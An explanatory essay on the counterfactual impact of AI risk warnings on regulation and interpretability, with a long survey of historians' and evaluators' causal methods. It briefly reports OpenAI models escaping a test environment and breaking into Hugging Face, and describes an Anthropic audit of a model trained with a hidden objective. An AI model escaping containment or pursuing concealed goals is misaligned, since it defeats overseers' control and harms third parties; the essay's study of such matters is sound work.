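# The counterfactual impact of AI risk warnings on regulation and interpretability research

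## The warnings, the rules and the research that followed

AI risk advocacy means warning the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, along with the campaigning, lobbying and funding meant to get people to act on it. The catastrophes range from AI-designed chemical weapons to machines that people can no longer control. Advocates usually distinguish these from the present harms AI causes through discrimination, misinformation and job loss, though many worry about both.

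The current wave of advocacy began in about 2014. Since then, governments have written rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and research into what goes on inside neural networks has grown quickly. Whether the warnings deserve credit for either depends on their counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the warnings.

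### Who the advocates are

Many of the people who warn about AI risk are academics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. Campaign groups organise the open letters and lobby for laws. The best known are the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks. The funders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped to found two such groups, and Elon Musk, who gave $10 million for research grants in January 2015, as the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported at the time.

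The heads of AI companies also belong on the list, but they are an awkward case because they sell the technology they warn about. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported two suspicions about their motives. Brian Merchant, the paper's technology columnist, thought talk of an apocalypse was good marketing because it made a company's product sound powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz wondered whether the warnings served the executives' calls for regulation; Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then taken part when legislators wrote the laws. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company's support for regulation draws accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", in which an industry takes control of the rules meant to restrain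 it.

None of this shows that the warnings are insincere, but anyone measuring their impact has to account for the fact that some of the people giving them also speak for the industry. Hurst's *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* recounts a 2023 speech in which Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, warned American politicians about AI and asked them for an agency to license the most powerful systems.

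### The main warnings

- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a machine far more intelligent than people might slip out of their control.
- 11 January 2015: The Future of Life Institute's first open letter on AI called for research to keep the technology "robust and beneficial".
- 22 March 2023: The same institute published the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training the strongest models.
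- 1 May 2023: Hinton announced that he had left Google.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, a single sentence ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI down.
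- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies agreed.

The early warnings were mildly worded, which made them easy to sign. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends research on getting AI systems to do what people want, and its closest reference to a catastrophe is the phrase "potential pitfalls". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists all three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the first 70 or so signatories. The full list also includes Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

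The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was much blunter. It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The risks it cited, some present and some future, were propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. Much of the rest proposed measures to legislators: new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. One line also called on researchers to make today's systems more "interpretable".

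Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the letter. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by 5 May, and the count on its website later reached 31,810. A few heads of smaller AI companies signed, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, but executives of the largest companies did not.

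Hinton left Google five weeks later. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted responsibly, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

At the end of May the executives did sign a statement. Its 22-word text, given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", and compares it to the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but no leader of Meta did.

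Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, attributed the executives' change of heart to the new statement's lack of detail. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The new one-sentence statement had even less nuance, but it did not call for a pause or anything else that could limit a company's options. Hendrycks defended its brevity, saying that a long statement can bury its message and give people small details to object to. The linguist Emily Bender, whose work the pause letter cites in its first footnote, wanted attention on the "real harms" companies were already causing. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the statement anyway. He had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time.

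The signatories of the 2025 statement went further than a pause and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. Its selling point was the political range of its signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the first to sign. A Future of Life Institute newsletter gave an early count of almost 65,000 names, and the total has since passed 134,000.

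In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down yet. Their request followed a security breach in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said that week that the industry might have to pace development, and Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that he linked this to the breach.

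Amodei's essay followed in September, and Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed with it. Amodei's reasons for slowing down were the Hugging Face breach and AI's growing part in building its own successors. He also wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the danger. So one of the most prominent people now asking for a slowdown attributes his change of mind to recent events and thinks the best-known earlier request was premature.

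### The rules and institutes

Governments took their first steps on frontier AI in the same months as the 2023 letters.

- United States, July 2023: The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies.
- China, 2023: The government began to require official approval for public chatbots.
- United States, October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order under which developers of the largest models had to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
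- United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023: The government held the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- United Kingdom, November 2023: The government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models.
- European Union, August 2024: The AI Act came into force. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans the most dangerous uses and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models.
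- United States, summer 2026: Federal officials used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models for several weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of another.

Some of these measures originated before the letters, although the order of events suggests that the warnings had some influence. The European Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the pause letter, when GPT-3 was the model under discussion.

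### What interpretability is

Interpretability is research into what goes on inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it does. It is needed because a language model's behaviour comes from training, not from code that engineers write line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Engineers can read every weight, but they can't tell from the weights alone why the model behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch named by Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, tries to reverse-engineer the model's computation, much as a programmer might work out what a program does without its source code.

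In a 2025 experiment, for example, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The successful teams' tools included a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate patterns, many of which match a single recognisable idea. An investigator can then see which ideas are active while the model writes an innocent-looking answer. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment did not test interpretability alone.

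Interpretability research appeals to people who fear a catastrophe because a dangerous model might behave well whenever people are watching, and examining its inner workings might reveal the danger. Companies also have ordinary reasons to want to know why their products fail. Much of the disagreement over how much credit the warnings deserve for the field comes from this overlap in motives.

### The two opposed answers

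Tegmark gave the advocates' answer in September 2023, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). No laboratory had paused, but he said he had never expected one to do so immediately. He had wanted to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down, since many kept quiet for fear of looking like scaremongers. He was delighted with the progress on that aim, citing hearings in the US Senate, politicians newly comfortable with the subject, and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He also mentioned the coming British summit as a sign that the ideas were there for governments to use, though he did not say that the letter had brought it about.

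His colleague Mark Brakel gave Hurst more specific evidence. The letter had been cited at a Senate hearing, and the European Parliament had sent a formal reply. The letter therefore reached people in government, but the hearing might have happened anyway, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and legislators had almost certainly noticed it. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* also credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, but quoted the technology investor Reid Hoffman, who thought its organisers had lost the trust of AI developers because of it.

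A sceptical reader gave the opposite answer in the comments under Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader granted that AI risk advocates had foreseen the progress of AI but doubted that they had changed its course. Many of these advocates came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Matthews, a former journalist, had written in 2015 that the movement's interest in AI might be a serious wrong turn, but by 2026 he thought he had been badly mistaken.

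He argued that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) had already spread the idea of murderous machines. Given what language models could now do, he thought the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same statements without a movement to prompt them. He thought a campaign group had probably contributed something to Australia's plans for an AI safety institute, but that the government might have acted anyway, because it talked mostly about deepfake pornography and jobs. He also argued that companies would have paid for interpretability research regardless, because customers do not want a black box.

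Films explain why a senator would recognise the idea of a rogue machine, but they do less to explain a summit restricted to frontier models or a proposal to track computing power.

Some of the replies missed his point. One participant answered that interpretability tools can already detect hidden misbehaviour, and another had to explain that the question was whether advocates had made the research start earlier or grow faster. The first participant then offered more relevant evidence, a rough comparison of companies' safety ratings with the number of citations to their recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI far ahead of the rest. If customer demand were the whole explanation, one would expect a smaller gap, since all these companies have customers. However, the count came from a quick search, and the participant expected people to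 dispute what it included.

Another participant listed better-staffed government institutes, independent groups that test models, and training programmes for new researchers, and argued that people with the movement's motives had taken lower-paid jobs to build them. He conceded that some of this would have happened anyway, but said that getting it earlier was still worth something. A critic objected that he had not addressed what would have happened without the movement. He replied that people could argue endlessly about any single example, but that the movement was involved in so many of them that common sense suggested it had some influence. He thought closer examination would support one example, the non-profit Redwood Research and its early work on "AI control", methods for using a model safely even if it is untrustworthy.

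One commenter, who believed the advocates had made a good deal of difference, thought the sceptic could have made a more damaging criticism. The advocates' early efforts might have made the race to build advanced AI start sooner and run faster, by inspiring the people who went on to lead it.

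## How historians and policy analysts test whether something made a difference

People arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum often misunderstood one another because they meant different things by "making a difference". Some meant institutes that would not exist without the movement, and others meant research that would have started later without it. Historians, political scientists and the evaluators who advise charitable funders face the same problem with every claim of influence. They cannot rerun history without the supposed cause, so they need a substitute, such as a reasoned guess about what would have happened or a similar country where the cause was absent.

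### Existence, timing and content

AI risk advocacy can have three kinds of counterfactual impact. It has an existence effect if something would not exist without it, for example if no government would have held a summit on frontier AI without the warnings. It has a timing effect if the thing would otherwise have come later. Britain, for example, might have set up its AI Safety Institute in 2026 instead of 2023. It has a content effect if the thing would otherwise have taken a different form. The pause letter cannot explain why the European Union has an AI Act, since the Commission had proposed the Act two years earlier, but advocates could still have changed what it requires of the companies that make general-purpose models.

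How much credit advocates deserve for a law depends on the kind of effect they had. If they brought the law forward by two years, they can take credit for those two years of the law and whatever those years made possible, but not for its effects a decade later. If the law would never have passed without them, their effect lasts as long as the law does. Changing the law's content can even be harmful, if the advocates turned legislators' attention away from a danger that later comes and towards one that never does.

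### Overdetermination

Suppose two marksmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If either marksman had not fired, the man would have died anyway from the other's bullet. He would have survived only if neither had fired. His death is overdetermined, meaning it had several causes, any one of which would have been enough.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, discusses why the great powers have not fought one another since 1945. Many people credit nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller thought the weapons were redundant, because the memory of the Second World War, the superpowers' contentment with what they had, Soviet ideology and the fear of escalation would have kept the peace without them. Fearon points out that even if Mueller is right, he would also need to ask whether nuclear weapons would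 have kept the peace without those other factors. To show that one cause mattered more than another, an analyst has to imagine each without the other.

The same goes for the warnings and ChatGPT. The sceptic on the Forum may be right that governments would have acted after ChatGPT without any warnings, and they might also have eventually acted on the warnings without ChatGPT. If both are true, each side can correctly say that the cause the other side favours was unnecessary.

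Hindsight bias is another reason to be careful with the claim that something "would have happened anyway". Levy (2015) explains in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that people who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was more likely than it seemed beforehand. The end of the Cold War looked highly improbable until it happened, and some people now regard it as overdetermined. AI regulation may look inevitable today for the same reason.

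Sometimes an event triggers an outcome that another event would soon have triggered anyway. The United States escalated its war in Vietnam after the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965. Some accounts treat the attack as an important cause, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another will soon come along. If Bundy was right, the attack affected the timing of the escalation and little else. The same may be true of ChatGPT's effects, since several companies were building chatbots in 2022, and of the effects of any single open letter.

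### Two ways to divide the credit

An invented case makes it easier to see how two causes can share a result. Suppose regulation has two possible causes. One is a capability shock, a sudden public demonstration of what AI can do, and the other is a campaign of warnings. Put the amount of regulation on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What happens | Amount of regulation |
|---|---|
| Shock and warnings | 1 |
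| Shock alone | 0.6 |
| Warnings alone | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Given that the shock happened, the counterfactual impact of the warnings is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Given the warnings, the counterfactual impact of the shock is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. These add up to 1.3, which is more than the actual total of 1, because the two causes reinforce each other. The shock alone would produce 0.6 and the warnings alone would produce 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, so it is counted twice, once in each cause's impact.

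The Shapley value avoids this double counting. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide what a group of players earn by working together. To calculate it, an analyst adds the causes one at a time, notes how much each one adds, and averages over every possible order. If the shock comes first, the warnings add 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the warnings come first, they add 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The Shapley value of the warnings is the average, 0.25. The shock adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, for an average of 0.75, so the two shares add up to 1.

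The right number for estimating how much regulation would be missing today if the advocates had not acted is 0.4, because the shock did happen. For dividing credit among everyone responsible, so that the shares don't add up to more than the total regulation, the right number is 0.25.

When a donor was deciding in 2015 whether to pay for warnings, nobody knew whether a shock was coming. The warnings would be worth 0.4 if it came and 0.1 if it did not. At even odds, their expected value was 0.25, the same as the Shapley value, but a donor who was confident of a shock would have expected more.

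The Shapley value gives each of the two marksmen half the responsibility for the death, which seems fair, but this doesn't mean that either could have prevented half of it by staying at home. The calculation also assumes that the two causes are separate. If the warnings inspired some of the people who built ChatGPT, removing the warnings would also change the shock.

In real cases, historians and analysts can observe only the top row of the table. To judge the warnings, they most need the 0.6, the amount of regulation that the shock would have produced by itself, and most of their methods are ways of estimating it.

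### Counterfactual history

Fearon argues that without an experiment, researchers can test a causal claim only by imagining the same case without the cause or by finding real cases where the cause was absent. Many historians dislike imagining cases, and E. H. Carr dismissed it as a parlour game. But a historian who writes that a letter led to a Senate hearing implies that without the letter there would probably have been no hearing. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that factual and counterfactual claims differ only in degree, because both depend on their assumptions, their logic and how well they fit the evidence.

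Fearon's main example is Stephen Van Evera's theory about the First World War. In 1914 many European leaders believed that whoever attacked first would have a huge advantage, a belief historians call the cult of the offensive. Van Evera, a political scientist, argued that this belief was a major cause of the war. He imagined the same leaders in the same crisis, but with an accurate view of how strong defenders were, and asked how they would rationally have behaved. He concluded that they would have mobilised more slowly and might have sent their armies to their own trenches instead of across frontiers, and that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small.

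Scott Sagan, another political scientist, objected that Van Evera had changed more than he realised. States with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have tempted their rivals into smaller wars. Those wars could have upset the balance of power and led to a big one. Fearon uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "cotenability" for what Sagan found missing. A counterfactual is cotenable if the imagined change could have happened while everything else in the argument stayed the same.

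The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin turned rules like this into a checklist in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Their six criteria are:

- Clarity: state exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow.
- Logical consistency: make sure that the assumptions fit with one another and with the change (this is cotenability).
- Historical consistency: rewrite as few known facts as possible.
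- Theoretical consistency: rely on theories that have good support.
- Statistical consistency: respect what is known about how often one thing follows another.
- Projectability: use principles that people can also test on real events.

The rule about changing as little history as possible is the easiest to apply. Levy's favourite examples are events that nearly went the other way. The plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 could easily have failed, and a few hundred more votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is much harder to use, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed much else too. It is easy to imagine that the Future of Life Institute never published the pause letter, but a world in which nobody ever worried about AI would require changing far more history.

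The answer to a "what if" question also depends on how the imagined change comes about. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki 2020) illustrates this with a kitchen that has run out of oatmeal. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, there is still bread for breakfast. Virmajoki's solution is to remove the oatmeal and leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged, even if oatmeal doesn't usually disappear that way. A historian who imagines that the pause letter was never published faces the same choice. If its organisers had been busy that month, the people who signed it would still have been worried and might have spoken up elsewhere, but if hardly anyone had been worried, the later warnings would not have happened either.

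Virmajoki also thinks that the rule about small changes does not always apply. A far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, though it is harder to reason about because there may be no similar cases to compare it with. The rule matters more when a historian wants to show that events could easily have gone another way. The historian Paul Schroeder noticed that a big change alters too much to explain what really happened, while a small one alters too little. Imagining that the pause letter never appeared is reasonable but reveals little about a decade of advocacy. To judge the whole decade, one has to imagine a large change and accept a much less certain answer.

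Short chains of causes deserve more trust than long ones. Suppose someone claims that journalists covered the letter and that a senator called a hearing because of the coverage. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the one before, the whole claim has a 64 per cent chance. If the claim adds that the hearing led to a law, that the law made companies behave more safely, and that this prevented an accident, the chance falls to about 33 per cent, with the same odds at each step. Levy recommends predictions that don't reach far into the imagined future, and cites later work in which Fearon showed that even a simple system with known rules can soon become hard to predict.

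People in the imagined history can also react to the changed circumstances. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replied that German leaders would have foreseen this and had a strong motive to fight before it happened. Advocates can react too. Two months after the pause letter, a different group published the extinction statement. If the letter had never appeared, the statement might have received the attention instead, so the letter may have mattered less than the advocacy as a whole.

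All this depends on a theory of how people behave, and theories of politics are weak. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed to find that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to suit itself. Virmajoki is more relaxed about this and would map the possible histories under each theory instead of looking for a single correct one. The danger is greatest when the person proposing the counterfactual has something to gain. Levy calls the results "counterfactuals of convenience", and politicians use them when they defend a policy by describing the disaster that any other choice would have caused. An AI risk campaigner can easily imagine that governments would have ignored AI without the warnings, and a sceptic can just as easily imagine that the release of ChatGPT would have got their attention anyway.

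Levy recommends testing the rival accounts against the same facts. He praises Frank Harvey's study of whether a President Gore would have invaded Iraq. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, those of his likely advisers, public opinion and intelligence failures, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. A similar study of AI policy would look at what officials were planning before the warnings reached them. It could make one account much more believable than the other, but it could not prove either.

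### Process tracing

Process tracing investigates a historical event much as a detective investigates a crime, by looking for the traces each suspect would have left, usually without asking what would have happened in another world. The investigator lists the possible explanations for the event, works out what documents, meetings and dates to expect if each were true, and checks them against the record.

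Not all traces are equally useful. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, sorts them by two properties. A prediction is certain if the trace must be there when the explanation is true, and unique if no other explanation would produce it. Combining the two gives four tests. The examples in this table are invented, and the claim under test is that the pause letter led a government to adopt a new rule:

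| Test | Trace to look for | If it is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop (certain, not unique) | The officials who wrote the rule had heard of the letter beforehand | Little support | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun (unique, not certain) | A private memo in which the minister orders the rule because of the letter | Strong support | Little damage |
| Doubly decisive (both) | A candid and complete record showing that the letter decided the matter | The claim stands | The claim fails |
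| Straw in the wind (neither) | The minister's speeches echo the letter's wording | Slight support | Slight doubt |

Van Evera's example of a hoop test is whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the killing. A suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in the state does not prove guilt. His example of a doubly decisive test is film from a bank's security camera, which can either convict a suspect or clear one. According to BetterEvaluation, a website for programme evaluators, evaluators rarely get such evidence. Van Evera admits that most of the predictions scholars work with are only straws in the wind.

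Many disputes are about how strong a test is. In the 1960s historians uncovered a December 1912 meeting at which the German Kaiser and his military leaders talked belligerently about war. Some took it as smoking-gun proof that the German elite was plotting one. Critics answered that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he did not mean, so he could have talked this way without a plot. Similarly, a minister who quotes the extinction statement in a speech may have acted because of it, or may have wanted a striking line for a policy already settled.

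Missing records cause the opposite problem. Some historians believe that American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 in order to take the Philippines from Spain. Others reply that no diary, letter or archive mentions a conspiracy. That counts against the theory only if conspirators would have written about it, and careful ones may not have. Officials also often have no reason to record that an idea came from a lobbyist, so if a campaign group isn't named in the files, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

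### Odds and likelihood ratios

Certainty and uniqueness are matters of degree, and many scholars now prefer to express them as probabilities. The rule for doing so comes from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one explanation seems compared with a rival before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true.

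Suppose an analyst initially thinks that ChatGPT alone is three times as likely as the warnings to explain a new government agency. The prior odds for the warnings are 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. The analyst then searches the archives for a memo like the one in the table. The chance of finding it is 40 per cent if the warnings were the cause and 10 per cent if they were not, since the minister might have been flattering a campaigner. The likelihood ratio is 40/10 = 4. If the memo turns up, the odds rise to 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 60/90 and the odds fall to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. The memo is smoking-gun evidence because finding it raises the explanation's probability much more than failing to find it lowers it.

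*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), the clearest guide to using this rule in case studies, insists that an explanation be compared with a specific rival, because the same evidence can be strong against one rival and useless against another. In its example, the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. "The warnings did nothing" is a poor rival because it doesn't specify what else caused the regulation. An analyst needs to name that cause, whether it was ChatGPT, competition with China or a minister's wish to look modern.

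Rival explanations should also exclude one another, which is hard to arrange when two causes may have worked together. Fairfield and Charman solve this by treating different mixtures of causes as separate explanations. For a president who broke a promise to protect domestic industry, they distinguish five, ranging from almost entirely the public interest, through an equal mixture, to almost entirely personal gain. One could do the same for AI regulation, with "mainly the shock" at one end and "mainly the warnings" at the other, but it would be difficult to define exactly what counts as "mainly".

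Researchers also disagree about what prior probabilities to give competing explanations. Fairfield and Charman criticise the political scientist Andrew Bennett for assigning a prior of 40 per cent to the explanation that a moral taboo has kept nuclear weapons from being used. Bennett had described this explanation and its two rivals as about equally plausible, so each should have started at a third. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to use equal priors, to try several different priors, or to publish only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own starting odds. In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), Bennett wrote that he was more excited by their later book on the subject than by any other in years.

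Fairfield and Charman applied the method to a 2005 tax reform in Chile. The government publicly challenged the right-wing opposition to abolish a tax break that benefited the rich, calling it a "tremendous source of inequality". The opposition controlled the senate, and both it and its core supporters had always defended the tax break, yet it voted for abolition. This case is easier to study than most because the opposition's known position made it unlikely from the start that it would have voted that way anyway. Governments seldom had such a firm position on frontier AI before the warnings.

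The formula also shows why testimony from people with a stake in the answer is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that campaigners will claim credit for a law if they caused it, and an 80 per cent chance if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, so the claim hardly changes the odds. Officials have the opposite bias and may deny that anyone influenced them. Statements against the speaker's interest are more informative. Suppose campaigners would admit to having made no difference 20 per cent of the time when that was true, but only 10 per cent of the time when it was false. An admission would then halve the odds that they had made a difference. Testimony is also easy to double-count, because ten colleagues who all heard the same story from the same director provide little more evidence than one of them would.

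Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the numbers are partly arbitrary. Writing them down may mainly help two people who disagree see which number they disagree about. The method also gives the probability that an explanation is right, not the size of an effect. An analyst could be 95 per cent sure that the warnings influenced a law and still think they changed only one paragraph of it.

### Comparing countries

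Researchers can look for a real place that went without the warnings instead of imagining a history without them. In the simplest version of this method, which John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century, they find two cases that are alike in everything except the supposed cause and see whether the result differs.

Politics rarely offers such a pair, and comparisons of a few cases easily go wrong. Fearon describes how authors "load up" their explanations. They study a few countries and list five conditions that were all present wherever the result occurred, so they can't tell which of the five mattered. Sekhon, a political scientist, adds that Mill's method works only if a cause always produces its effect. His example is the theory that foreign threats cause revolutions. Barbara Geddes found countries that faced threats and had no revolution, which disproves the theory if threats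 must always lead to revolutions. Sekhon shows that if threats only make revolutions more likely, her cases don't disprove it, and her own data support it. So if a country heard many warnings about AI and passed no law, that alone doesn't show that warnings are useless.

Difference-in-differences is a more reliable design. It compares how much two places changed, so they don't have to begin at the same level. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after. The average restaurant in New Jersey gained the equivalent of about 0.6 full-time workers, while the average restaurant in Pennsylvania lost about 2.2. The estimated effect of the higher wage is therefore 0.6 − (−2.2) = 2.8 extra full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant. This estimate is right only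 if employment in New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have changed by the same amount as in Pennsylvania's, which is itself a counterfactual claim. Fearon argues that statistical comparisons in general need an assumption about what would have happened, even when nobody states it.

When no single neighbour is similar enough to serve as a comparison, researchers can combine several places into one, a technique known as synthetic control. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used it to study a large anti-smoking programme that California began after a vote in 1988. They first excluded every state that had introduced a big tobacco programme or a large tax rise of its own, which left 38. They then combined several of these, giving some more weight than others, into an artificial California whose cigarette sales had matched the real one's for years before the programme. By 2000,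 the real California was selling about 26 fewer packs per person each year than the artificial one.

For AI, that step would leave few countries, perhaps none. People in much of the world could use ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and newspapers everywhere reported the pause letter. ChatGPT and the letter also came only four months apart, so comparing each country before and after 2023 would not separate their effects. China approved chatbots before their release without a public campaign like the one in the West, but its government had its own reasons to control what chatbots told people, so it is a poor stand-in for a Europe without warnings. Governments also copy one another. If the warnings influenced Britain, and Britain's summit influenced France, then France can't be used as a country without the warnings.

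Statistical models can always produce an estimate for a world that nobody has seen. PoliSciData's *When History Misleads* summarises work by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng showing that when a counterfactual lies far outside the data, the estimate depends mostly on the model's assumptions. A rich democracy with ChatGPT where nobody had ever heard a warning about AI risk is one such counterfactual.

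Comparisons are more promising on a smaller scale, for instance between American states, or between people who do and do not read a warning in an experiment. These can show whether warnings change opinions or votes, but not how the world would have developed without them. Comparisons between places can still depend on self-serving testimony, even when they count laws rather than anecdotes, because someone has to decide which places had strong campaigns. If that information comes from the campaigners' own annual reports, the places that seem to have had the most activity may simply be those where campaigners made the biggest claims about their work.

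### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different way to think about a shock and a campaign in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington over several years, and found that problems, proposals and political moods developed separately. The people he interviewed rarely began with a problem and then searched for the best solution. Problems came to officials' attention through statistics, complaints and disasters. Specialists developed and revised proposals for years, often before anyone in power was interested. The public mood changed, and elections replaced the people in charge.

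Major change became likely when the three met. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window and thought it seldom stayed open for long. He used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who keep a proposal ready, wait for a window and then attach the proposal to whatever problem has opened it. They also spend years getting others used to the idea, so that it no longer sounds strange when a window opens.

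This account suggests that ChatGPT and the warnings may both have contributed to regulation, so arguing over which one caused it may be a mistake. ChatGPT could have opened the policy window while advocates supplied some of the proposals. The pause letter's list of measures, which includes audits, new regulators and oversight of computing power, looks much like the work of policy entrepreneurs. In the invented case, the shock alone was worth 0.6 and the combination 1. Kingdon's theory gives one reason the combination might be worth more, which is that a worried government with no proposal at hand may do little, or may do something else.

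The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. Analysts usually recognise a window after a law has passed, and if no law passes they can say that the window was closed. The theory also offers no way to estimate how much a particular entrepreneur added. If one group had not been ready with a plan for testing models, another group or a civil servant might have had a similar one. Entrepreneurs' own accounts are unreliable on this point because they remember the years they spent preparing and may not know who else was doing the same.

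### How evaluators approach it

Funders often want to know whether a programme made a difference even when no good comparison exists. John Mayne, who worked at Canada's Office of the Auditor General, developed contribution analysis for this situation around 2000. The evaluator tries to show that a reasonable person would accept that the programme contributed to a result, which is a more modest goal than measuring its counterfactual impact.

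The work begins with a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the programme was supposed to work. For the pause letter, it might be that famous signatories attracted press coverage, the coverage made legislators curious enough to ask their staff for options, and the staff borrowed from the letter's list. The evaluator writes down what each step assumes and what else could explain it, then collects the existing evidence into a draft "contribution story". Sceptical readers look for the weakest link, and the evaluator gathers more evidence on it, then strengthens or revises the story. If the press coverage is well documented but nobody can show that the staff read the letter, the evaluator interviews the staff next.

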